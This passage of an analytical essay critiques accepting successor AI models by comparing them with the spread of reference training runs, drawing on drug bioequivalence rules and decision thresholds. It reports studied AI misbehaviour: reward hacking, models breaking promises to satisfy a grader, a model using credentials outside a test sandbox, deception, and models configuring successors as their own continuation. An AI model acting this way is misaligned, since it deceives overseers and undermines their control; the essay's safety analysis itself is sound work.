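A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the generic produces about the same level of the active ingredient in the blood as the original. Normally, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two average levels must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. *The bioequivalence of highly variable drugs and drug products* (2005) calls a drug highly variable if its level in the same person varies by 30% or more from one occasion to the next. Such drugs are generally safe, but they have difficulty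 meeting the requirement because a trial needs a great many volunteers to measure the average difference precisely enough.

The FDA therefore widens the limits for these drugs in proportion to their natural variation. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, gives the condition as

|μ(T) − μ(R)| < ln(1.25) × σ(WR)/0.25

μ(T) and μ(R) are the averages of the logarithm of the blood level for the generic and the original. σ(WR) is the standard deviation of that logarithm when the same person takes the original more than once. If σ(WR) is 0.472 (variability of about 50%), the right-hand side is 0.42, and the ratio of the averages may be from 66% to 152%.

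This is close to the variability rule, but the FDA restricts it. The wider limits apply only if the trial's estimate of σ(WR) is at least 0.294, or about 30% variability. The ratio observed in the trial must also be between 80 and 125%, however variable the drug is. So the scaling allows more uncertainty about the average difference, but not a larger observed difference.

Only the original drug's variability can widen the limits. Schuirmann explains that a simpler trial, in which each volunteer takes each product once, would mix this variability with the generic's own and with differences in how individuals respond to the two products. So the FDA requires a trial in which volunteers take the original at least twice. A developer would similarly have to ensure that neither test noise nor extra variability in the new training process widens the tolerance.

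European regulators also cap the widening. The table gives the limits for the ratio of the averages, as listed by Certara, which sells drug-modelling software.

| Variability of the original | FDA limits | European limits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77 to 130% | 80 to 125% |
| 40% | 71 to 141% | 75 to 134% |
| 50% | 66 to 152% | 70 to 143% |
| 60% | 61 to 164% | 70 to 143% |

The limits are still somewhat arbitrary. Under the FDA's rule, a drug with an estimated variability just below 30% must meet limits of 80 to 125%, while one just above 30% must meet limits of 77 to 130%. The two systems also treat the same drug differently. An international guideline on highly variable drugs might reconcile them, but in September 2025 Zhang and colleagues did not expect the drafting to reach its next stage until June 2027. Meanwhile, the FDA has published its final guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing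 Bioequivalence* (2026). According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Finalizes Two Key Bioequivalence Guidances for Industry*, it covers the scaled method in more detail than the 2001 version it replaces.

The reason for widening the limits matters more than the exact numbers. Schuirmann attributes the reasoning to the pharmacologist Leslie Benet, among others. The original drug has been through clinical trials and is assumed to be safe and effective. If blood levels vary widely in the patients who take it, those patients must be able to tolerate a wide range of levels. The limits can therefore be based on the natural variation, because there is evidence that this variation is harmless.

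The variability rule has no such evidence behind it. Patients have lived with the high and low levels of the original drug, but people have used only one of the five reference runs. A closer parallel would be variation in the predecessor's behaviour. If its acceptance of correction had ranged from 80 to 95% across different kinds of task over months of use, and nobody had come to harm, the developer would have some reason to think 87% was tolerable. Even that would be weaker than the evidence for a drug, because a patient's blood level goes up and down, while a successor's lower rate persists.

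*The bioequivalence of highly variable drugs and drug products* distinguishes highly variable drugs from highly variable drug products, a term it reserves for poor-quality formulations in which one tablet may differ from the next. Variation between tablets doesn't show how much variation patients can tolerate. A large spread between training runs looks more like this inconsistent manufacturing than like a patient's tolerance for different doses.

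For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in the blood level can be dangerous, the FDA uses scaling to tighten the limits. It changes 1.25 in the formula to 1.11 and 0.25 to 0.10, so the limits are 90 to 111% when σ(WR) is 0.10. The generic must also meet the standard limits of 80 to 125%, and its variability must be shown to be less than 2.5 times the original's. Accepting correction should probably be treated the same way when a model controls something important. A small spread between runs could then justify a stricter tolerance, but a large spread could never justify one looser than a fixed limit.

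European regulators use a similar comparison for genetically modified crops. Under guidance that the European Food Safety Authority issued in 2011, companies grow the modified crop alongside its conventional counterpart and at least six other conventional varieties. The variation among those varieties sets the equivalence limits for each nutrient or other trait. People have eaten such varieties for years, so there is some evidence that the variation is harmless. In 1999, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer complained in *Nature* that regulators who relied on an earlier concept, substantial equivalence, had never defined how much a crop could differ and still count as equivalent, and that chemical similarity did not prove safety. The campaign group Testbiotech has argued that data from a broad enough mix of varieties and growing conditions can hide real effects of the modification.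 Noisier training creates the same problem by widening the tolerance for changes in a successor's values.

### Setting the margin by its consequences

Instead of measuring what usually varies, a developer can ask how much harm a difference could do. For an idealised agent, there is a simple answer. Let U and V be utility functions, which give every outcome a number for how good it is, and suppose that U represents what the developer wants and V what the successor pursues. Suppose also that U and V differ by at most d on every outcome. Let u be the best available outcome according to U, and v the best according to V. Then

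U(v) ≥ V(v) − d ≥ V(u) − d ≥ U(u) − 2d

The outer steps hold because U and V differ by at most d, and the middle step holds because v maximises V. An agent that optimises V therefore loses at most 2d, measured by U. If the developer can accept a loss of 10 on its own scale, a difference of up to 5 on every outcome is safe. If the agent falls short of the best outcome by e, measured by V, the maximum loss rises to 2d + e.

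The bound cannot be any tighter. Suppose two outcomes are worth 10 and 8 under U and 9 each under V. The functions differ by only 1 on each outcome, but an agent that optimises V may choose the second and lose 2 under U. The bound also covers only one replacement, and the losses from many could add up.

A small average difference gives no such protection. Suppose U and V agree on 999 of 1,000 outcomes, with values between 0 and 1, the best being worth exactly 1. The remaining outcome is a disaster, worth −100 according to U but 2 according to V. The average difference between the functions is only about 0.1, yet an agent that optimises V will choose the disaster, because V ranks it highest, and end up 101 below the best outcome as measured by U. With a million outcomes and still only one disagreement, the average difference falls to about 0.0001 and the loss is still 101.

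The score for accepting correction is an average of this kind. A successor at 87% might resist slightly more often in every sort of task, or it might behave like its predecessor except in the 5% of test cases where someone tries to stop it deleting data, and resist in all of those. A limit of five points on the average would allow both. To apply the 2d bound, the developer would need to know the largest difference in any situation, which no finite test can establish. The bound also assumes that the model optimises a fixed utility function, and a real model may not. But the developer can at least set separate limits for the situations in which resistance would do the most damage.

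The bound can also be much too pessimistic. If one function gives two options values of 10 and 8, and another gives them 100 and 80, the functions differ by as much as 90, although they always lead to the same choice. Joar Skalse and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with STARC, a family of distance measures for reward functions. A reward function scores what an agent does at each step. STARC measures first remove any part of each function that cannot affect which behaviour is best, such as a bonus for approaching a goal and an equal penalty for moving away, which cancel out. They then rescale both functions to the same size and calculate how far apart they are.

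Skalse and colleagues proved that these distances limit regret, which is the reward an agent loses by following the wrong function. Suppose an agent changes its behaviour without doing worse under one function. Its loss under the other is then at most a constant times the distance, where the loss is measured as a share of the gap between that other function's best and worst possible results. They also proved that when the distance is large, some change of this kind causes a large loss. A developer who knew the constant could therefore turn a limit on acceptable losses into a limit on distance. But the method requires explicit reward functions, and nobody can write down one that captures a language model's values, so for now developers have to estimate the harm one situation at a time.

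### Costlier mistakes, stricter cut-offs

Besides choosing a margin, the developer has to decide how sure to be that the successor falls within it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

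Uygun Tunç and Tunç discuss Heather Douglas's well-known analysis of research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers accept weak evidence, they will raise more false alarms and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation, but if they insist on strong evidence, they will miss more real effects and public health will suffer. Douglas concludes that researchers should weigh these harms when they choose a threshold of evidence.

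Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject this as an account of how science should work. Following Isaac Levi, they argue that accepting a claim as true is different from acting on it. A government can reasonably act on weak evidence to prevent a disaster, but that gives scientists no reason to regard the evidence as strong. Their objection does little to undermine the argument here, because releasing a model is an action. The harm a mistake could cause should not affect the developer's estimate of how often the successor accepts correction, but it should affect whether the developer releases the successor based on that estimate.

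Let p be the probability that the successor is unacceptable, H the cost of releasing an unacceptable one, and C the cost of rejecting an acceptable one. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if p × H is less than (1 − p) × C, or

p < C/(C + H)

For a model that drafts letters, a wrong release might be nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, so the developer could accept a 10% chance that releasing it is wrong. For a model that administers a hospital's computers, the ratio might be 99 to 1, and the developer could accept only a 1% chance.

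Suppose that both uses require a model to accept correction in at least 85% of cases, and that the successor does so in 870 of 1,000 test interruptions. If the developer had no strong expectations beforehand, the probability that the true rate is below 85% is about 3%, which is low enough for the letters but too high for the hospital. If the successor had scored the same 87% on 2,000 interruptions instead, the probability would be about 0.4%, low enough for both. The hospital would probably want a minimum much higher than 85%, because the stakes affect both the minimum and how certain one must be that the model meets it.

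A stricter cut-off need not create much more work. Banerjee and colleagues averaged several models' predictions and sent a case to a human expert when the combined prediction was too close to call or too sensitive to small changes in the input. Raising the threshold greatly reduced the number of wrong predictions that escaped review, in some settings almost to zero, and only moderately increased the number of cases the experts had to check.

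Uygun Tunç and Tunç also warn that people who may adjust a threshold to suit their values can make a claim as easy or as hard to establish as they like. A developer in a hurry could decide that delay is very expensive, which raises C and with it the acceptable chance of a bad release. The developer should therefore estimate C and H before anyone sees the successor's score. Someone outside the company should estimate them too, because much of H would fall on outsiders.

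## When the reference training is itself misaligned

A developer can set its cut-offs in advance, test every model thoroughly and still approve a bad successor if all its reference runs have the same fault. Five training runs can agree closely and all be wrong, just as five opinion polls can if they all miss the same voters.

### What the spread leaves out

A run's score on a value test is the sum of three parts:

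score = v + b + d

Here v is the score the developer intends, b is the shared bias, or the departure from v that runs of the procedure have in common, and d is the run's own deviation, which averages zero over many runs. Subtracting one run's score from another's cancels v and b, so the spread between runs depends only on d. The average of many runs comes close to v + b, but finding b from that average requires knowing v from another source.

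Suppose the developer in the invented example wants its models to accept correction in 99% of cases. The five runs average 90.6%, so the estimated shared bias is −8.4 points.

| Score | Intended score | Shared bias | Own deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 99 | −8.4 | −4.6 |
| 89 | 99 | −8.4 | −1.6 |
| 91 | 99 | −8.4 | +0.4 |
| 92 | 99 | −8.4 | +1.4 |
| 95 | 99 | −8.4 | +4.4 |

A successor at 87% passes the simplest version of the rule because it is within the range of the reference runs, even though it resists correction 13 times as often as the developer intended. A successor at 99% behaves exactly as intended but fails because it is four points above the best reference run, so the developer would treat the repair of the flaw as drift.

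More runs make this worse. With five, the 95% prediction interval is so wide that successors at 81% and 99% would both pass. With 39 runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would narrow to about 84–98%, and the corrected model would fail. Better control of training doesn't help either. If the developer removed all randomness from training, every run would score 90.6%, and the rule would require every successor to score exactly that.

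Once the developer has decided on 99%, five runs are enough to show the bias, although they gave only a very rough estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for b is about −13 to −4 points, which comfortably excludes zero.

A defender could amend the rule to limit only decreases. The successor at 99% would then pass, but so would the one at 87%. The amendment also assumes that the developer knows which direction is better. For some traits, such as how often a model refuses possibly risky requests, a developer can err in either direction, so it needs to know roughly where v is.

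### Errors that survive a change of seed

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied how often runs share a fault in reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every combination of task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

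Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 newly generated answers was best. Combining five reward models into an ensemble, so that one model's mistakes might cancel another's, improved the results. In one test, the summaries picked by a typical single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for an ensemble with five pretraining seeds.

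But some mistakes did not cancel out. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to score well, they found five flaws that the ensembles failed to prevent. Models trained for helpfulness began answering in lists. With three of the five reward models, and with the ensemble, lists rose to about half of all answers, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When models were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

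Averaging five models more than halves the random part of the error but leaves the shared part unchanged. One shared error may have come from the preference data, in which the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning pushed that slight preference far beyond anything in the data, just as every training path that Liu and colleagues tried amplified imbalances in its data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training makes a model's answers unlike the original examples, and that all the reward models extrapolate to these answers in the same wrong way. Some later researchers built ensembles that needed less compute, but the ones the paper discusses varied only the fine-tuning, which by the paper's own results leaves the members with more errors in common.

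A newer experiment concerns emergent misalignment, a fault much closer to values, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow field starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They tried several learning schedules, which control the size of the adjustments at each stage of training, to see whether any reached an equally low loss with less misbehaviour.

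They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both the lower loss and the better alignment score. The largest such advantage was small, and it shrank as they collected more answers, as a difference that is mostly noise would. They suggest that the runs either reached the same solution or reached different solutions that all had the problem.

This experiment varied the schedule but not the seed, and it used one model and one dataset, so it cannot show that reruns always share a fault. Indeed, O'Brien and colleagues found that misbehaviour spread outside its training context under some seeds but not others. But the variability rule has another problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that lower loss on the training examples went with worse misalignment for most of the models and datasets they examined. A developer with such data in its recipe would admit runs to the reference set for their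 low loss, and so would favour the most misaligned ones.

### How reinforcement learning gives runs a common direction

There are also theoretical reasons to expect shared faults. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning, using an equation inspired by population genetics. In the kind of training it covers, a model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Let π be the share of answers that show some behaviour, and g the amount by which those answers outscore the others, in standard deviations. Let L be the behaviour's log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). Then

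dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the recipe. The Beam developers fitted this constant to a single run. They then used the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning to predict how much reward it would gain in training that targeted various principles.

The equation has no term for the seed. If a behaviour is present at the start and g is positive, the behaviour grows in every run, and chance mainly affects how soon. Suppose g stays constant and the behaviour appears in 5% of answers at the start of one run and 6% at the start of another. When the second run reaches 50%, the first is at about 29%, and it reaches 50% after about 18% more training. A developer who stopped both runs when the second reached 50% would measure a gap of 21 points and set a generous tolerance. If the developer instead waited until both were near 100%, they would measure almost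 no gap, and in neither case could they tell from the gap that both runs were acquiring the same fault.

A trait can spread during training even if the reward doesn't target it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success, so a trait that tends to accompany high-scoring answers becomes more common. Whether a trait accompanies them depends mostly on the tasks, the grader and the starting model, which are the same across reruns of a recipe.

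Sometimes two ways of doing a task earn exactly the same reward. In the simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, training can then exaggerate the model's existing preference for one of them. A developer that repeats only the reinforcement learning to save money starts every run with the same preference, so the runs may not scatter. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model's motivations as depending on both what training selects for and which motivations were likely beforehand.

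*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) suggests how much a fixed reward helps to keep training runs similar. In what Zhong calls a toy project, a model with 2 billion weights chose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All 60 runs started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, though half used a different wording of the request for a reward. Without an outside standard, the runs diverged, and the resulting personas included a lover of the universe, a party loyalist and a producer of hyphenated nonsense. These runs would be useless as a reference set, since almost any successor would fit somewhere among them.

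### Reward-seeking

If training pushes runs in a common direction, one worrying possibility is that they all become reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a program playing a racing game learned to spin its boat in circles, though it had no notion of what a reward was. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. It may still behave perfectly. For instance, it might consider faking a pass on its software tests, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work honestly.

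The difficult case for the variability rule is reference training that is misaligned even though the developers acted in good faith. A model that accepts correction to help people can get the same score as one that accepts it because graders reward it. Two sets of reference models that differ in this way can also get the same score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart. Two copies of a model are fine-tuned on different invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's describe the reverse. If each copy then does what its supposed grader rewards, the model was responding to the grader.

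The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, a model has made an explicit promise to a supervisor and must choose between keeping it and completing a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
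|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning on documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Across 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during training, while that of other parties' preferences changed little. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

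These are stages of one run, so they don't show how much different seeds would vary. The case for a shared bias depends on why the trend appeared. Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so continued training makes a model more likely to find and rely on it. They also point to signs of reward-seeking in models from several developers, whose training recipes presumably differ far more than two runs of one recipe do.

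*Physics of RL* works out a version of this argument in a toy model. Intuitively, a habit suited to one task earns reward only when that task comes up, while reasoning about reward can help on every task. More varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if its starting probability is very low. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by roughly the same factor. If real training works the same way, the bias shared across runs may grow as developers add more kinds of task, even if the spread between runs stays the same.

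*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalizes such reasoning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about why traits spread have so far been qualitative, and such measurements would let researchers test them against one another.

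vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project, but its code and data are public. The result counts against any claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers. The theories could still be right if Olmo's training was too short or too uniform, but someone would have to check that. For now, a developer cannot assume that its own training recipe does or does not have this bias.

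### Reserving the rule for sound procedures

A defender may reply that the variability rule is meant only for training procedures the developer has already judged to be sound, and that the objection doesn't apply to those.

There is something to this, and the decomposition shows how much. For any successor,

distance from v ≤ size of b + distance from (v + b)

If the developer knows that the shared bias b is at most two points, then a successor at the bottom of the reference range, 4.6 points below the average run, is at most 6.6 points from the intended score. With the example's bias of 8.4 points, the same successor is 13 points away. So the rule limits the total error if someone has already established an upper bound on b.

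Whether the change is acceptable then depends on how the developer judged the recipe to be sound. Agreement between runs can't show this, because the runs share the bias b, which cancels out of every comparison between them. The developer's decision to use the recipe can't show it either, since whoever approved it may not have known about the bias. The predecessor's record in use is better evidence, but it covers only one run and reveals only the faults that users notice and report. For example, an assistant that pads its answers with lists might get very few complaints.

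That leaves testing against a stated requirement, but the developer has to watch for bias in the test too. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their trained models with a large reward model that had learned from the same preference data as the smaller reward models. They then had a general-purpose language model that had not seen those data compare the answers. This second evaluation revealed more reward hacking, with answers getting worse as models moved further from their starting point. A developer that evaluates its models with graders much like the ones that trained them may overestimate how sound its recipe is. Pu and colleagues mention a related result from systems that revise themselves, where acceptance scores can rise while correctness on outside tests falls.

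A developer that has done all this properly and has independent evidence that b is small must know v fairly well, so it could compare the successor with v directly. The best remaining argument for the rule is that it saves labor. A team might spend months reviewing the reference runs by hand, and could not repeat that for every new model. Measuring each new model's distance from those runs would be a quicker substitute.

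That is a reasonable way to save effort on traits that the team reviewed and the developer measures again in the successor. It isn't reasonable for other traits, because the team reviewed the old training procedure, and the new one that produced the successor may have its own biases.

### Standards that do not come from the runs

A developer can get v from a written specification of how its models should behave. If the specification requires a model to stop when an authorised person tells it to, the developer can write test cases from that sentence and set a requirement such as 99% without training a single reference run. Specifications can be vague, mistaken, or silent about a situation. But people can find and dispute a mistake in a document by reading it, which they can't do with a bias in the weights of every run.

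The difference between a specification and a spread is clearest when a developer deliberately improves its training recipe. OpenAI added a small amount of data about beneficial traits to a broader reinforcement learning programme. The resulting model was more truthful, more open to correction and more transparent, and it also improved on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception and harmful advice. Seemingly unrelated behaviour improved even when the added data came from a single field.

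If the reference runs lacked the extra data, a developer applying the range rule might find this model out of range on dozens of traits at once. A shift that broad does deserve a second look, as a defender of the rule could say, because emergent misalignment shows that narrow data can also move many traits in the wrong direction. But the range rule flags good and bad shifts alike, while a specification lets the developer tell which kind it has.

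For a few behaviours, a developer may want a fixed limit that applies however the reference runs behave, for instance on how often a model keeps deleting data after a person has told it to stop. Suppose the limit is one case in 1,000, and the five reference runs do it in 2 to 5% of cases. A successor at 3% is within the reference range but at 30 times the limit. Every reference run exceeds the limit too, so the developer learns that it needs a better training recipe, which the spread alone would not have shown. To enforce such a limit, someone has to think of the behaviour in advance, and the developer has to test for it extensively. Being 95% confident that a model meets this limit takes about 3,000 test cases without a single failure.

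OpenAI recently held back a model because it missed a standard of this general sort. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

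Nobody needed to know how reruns of the recipe would have behaved. If they had all deceived people as often as this model did, it would have fallen within training-run variability, and a developer following the variability rule could have released it. The company set its own standards and could have relaxed them, but in this case, at least, it held to them and gave up a planned release.

Pu and colleagues add that in a system that improves itself, any revision of the behavioural requirements needs authorisation, and someone must evaluate its effects on safety, alignment and the people it affects. In the invented example, lowering the requirement to let a model at 87% through would be valid only if a person with the authority to approve the change had considered its effects and agreed to it. This is more specific than approving a recipe in advance, because the person agrees to this particular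 change rather than to whatever the recipe may produce.

However, authorisation is only as reliable as the information it is based on. Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the test has changed. A predecessor that helps to build the successor should therefore not prepare the evidence for approving it, unless someone else checks that evidence. Workload is also a problem, because a reviewer with 400 changes to approve by Friday will probably approve nearly all of them.

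### Successors that improve on their makers

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a standard based on what a model does for the models after it. Greenblatt considers a future in which people hand AI systems virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors. He places such systems in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they create are even more so, without any of them taking over or causing a catastrophe. The first system would therefore not have to be perfect. This extends an older idea that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible.

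Greenblatt's standard distinguishes between successors that the variability rule treats alike. Successors at 87% and 95% both fall within the reference range, but if the predecessor is at 92%, the first is further from the intended 99% and the second is closer. A successor at 99% fails the variability rule but fully meets Greenblatt's standard. One successor's score would not be enough to apply the standard, because the seed alone could explain a change in either direction. The developer would need scores from several successors produced by the same process, and some understanding of how the predecessor goes about the work.

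Greenblatt says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to get into and whether it is real, but is fairly confident that something like it is. Given a good start, Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at perhaps over 90%, even with only about a month's lead. That is one person's estimate, and "a good start" requires a lot. The post mostly assumes that people have dealt separately with scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, and with anything else that would make tests very misleading.

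Those are large things to set aside. A reward-seeking predecessor would have an incentive to build successors that look better aligned to whoever grades them. People could not easily catch this by inspecting the work because, as Greenblatt says, making further deference go well is an open-ended task whose results they can't check effectively. Even with the basin, we would still need v, since "more aligned" has to mean more aligned with something. Greenblatt's answer is that the systems should follow a specification that keeps them corrigible to a group of people, or to an institution that people ultimately run.

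### The model chosen for comparison

The verdict on a successor can depend heavily on which model it is compared with, as figures Anthropic published in November 2026 show. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, close to the 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 but far below the 39% for Mythos 5.

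Suppose that reruns of each recipe would vary by up to five points in either direction. If the reference is Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 falls far outside that range, and a developer applying the simple rule would have to reject one of the largest improvements in the comparison. A hypothetical successor that broke out in 36% of scenarios would pass. If the reference is Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 passes because it differs very little from that model, and the hypothetical successor fails by a wide margin.

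Neither comparison shows whether 3.1% is acceptable. At that rate, the model would use outside credentials or files about 310 times in 10,000 such scenarios, though a properly secured sandbox should offer fewer openings than this one did. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. It also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A fixed limit would at least give an answer that doesn't depend on the predecessor. All three models would fail a 1% limit, while Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would pass a 5% limit and Mythos 5 would not.

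## Choosing among runs and repeating the test over generations

In the examples so far, the developer trains one successor and tests it. In practice, developers often train several candidates, keep one, and later do the same for the next model. Both the selection and the repetition let a model's values move further than the variability rule seems to allow.

### The best of ten runs

The rule compares a successor with runs that nobody picked, so it assumes that the successor is also a random draw. Suppose a developer trains ten runs with different seeds and keeps the one that scores highest on some trait. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In the invented example, where the mean is 90.6% and the standard deviation is 3.4 points, the highest would average about 95.8% and the lowest about 85.4%. Both are within two standard deviations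 of the mean, so a developer using that tolerance would usually accept either run.

If the developer knows the spread exactly and uses 95% limits, the highest of ten runs stays below the upper limit 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). With 20 runs, this falls to 60%. Most of the upward shift from picking the highest run comes from the first few runs, since even the highest of 100 averages only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

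The range of the five reference runs is a stricter test here. If the five reference runs and ten new runs are comparable, each of the 15 is equally likely to score highest, so the best new run has a two-in-three chance of scoring above the reference range. But if the developer uses the ten candidates as the reference set, the chosen run always passes because the range includes its score.

A single run could just as well produce a score of 95.8%, so one successor's score doesn't show whether anyone chose it. Scores from a series of successors might, because the average of four random runs has half the standard deviation of a single run. If four successors averaged 1.54 single-run standard deviations above the mean, that would be a very unlikely coincidence.

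Developers usually pick runs for ordinary reasons, such as performance. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, reports that performance after fine-tuning "noticeably varies" with the seed. The developers tried averaging the weights of several runs, but the average did not always beat the best single run, so they kept the best run at each model size.

There is nothing wrong with that, but a benchmark may be correlated with a value. If the correlation is r, choosing the best of ten runs on the benchmark shifts the value by r × 1.54 standard deviations on average. Suppose that runs with better programming scores tend to accept correction less often, with a correlation of −0.5. The chosen run would then accept correction in about 88% of cases instead of 90.6%. It would pass a test with 95% limits about nine times in ten, so the developer would probably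 choose a less correctable model without intending to or noticing.

The shift is small if the correlation is weak, as it was between accuracy and reliance on gender in the BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained. Developers could measure the correlation, but ten runs give only a rough estimate, since an observed value of −0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.86 to 0.19.

Public leaderboards can have the same effect. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), companies typically finish development with several variants that are good at different tasks, and a clear lead on a leaderboard can determine which one they release. On the Arena leaderboard, two finalists for the model Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, so part of the gap between the finalists could be due to chance. If voters like being told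 they are right, a company that follows their votes will tend to release its more flattering variant.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites a case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. Variants of one model resemble each other, so 27 of them offer less choice than 27 independent runs. In the paper's scenarios, they need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent runs. An outsider who sees only the winning score can't make this correction without knowing how many variants there were and how similar they were.

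A defender could choose the reference models the same way, so that each is also the best of ten runs on the same benchmark. That would make the comparison fair, but five reference models would then take 50 training runs. Any effect of the choice would also become a bias shared by all the models, which the spread among them would not reveal.

### Who does the choosing

A predecessor that helps to build its successor may also help to choose among the candidates. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, give a reason to care whether it does. They fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to when the model uses it. In different versions, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The statements contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

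The researchers then described a situation in which the model had developed a more capable successor on an operator's instructions and had to decide how to configure it. The original models configured the successor to follow the operator in 96% of cases and to be their own continuation in 4%. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation in 48%, 44% and 43% of cases, respectively. Models trained to identify with their weights or the running process, neither of which the successor would share, chose it in only 11% and 10%.

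These were multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version with only one seed. The results don't show that any model would do this when actually building a successor. But a few plain statements about identity changed the answers a great deal, and a developer might include such statements in training without expecting them to affect how the model treats its successors. The variability rule measures only how far apart two models are. The developer also needs to know who picked among the candidates and on what grounds, which means keeping a record of every candidate, not just the one chosen.

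### When a less harmful model is available

Having several equally good candidates can also create a duty to choose the best of them. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about US discrimination law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. A company can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but it can still lose if the other side shows that an alternative would have met the need with less harm.

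Black and colleagues argue that some equally accurate model almost always produces smaller disparities. If a company could have found such a model with reasonable effort, it did not need the one it used, so the common defense that it needed the model's accuracy fails. An appeals court reasoned similarly in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, decided soon after the Supreme Court introduced the disparate impact doctrine in 1971. It held that a practice is a business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would do the job equally well with less racial impact.

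Black and colleagues therefore want companies to show that they made a reasonable search for a better model before deployment. People harmed by a model rarely have the data or expertise to do this themselves, while developers already compare many versions and could easily compare their disparities too. A company should spend more on the search when the disparity is worse.

A dispute over the lending company Upstart shows a different use of the same kind of statistical margin. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then looked for alternatives by varying the model's inputs and training settings. Because Upstart's measure of performance was uncertain, the monitor treated any model whose performance fell within that uncertainty as comparable to Upstart's, and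 found several with smaller disparities. Upstart said this approach would unacceptably reduce accuracy and declined to adopt it, so the two sides reached an impasse.

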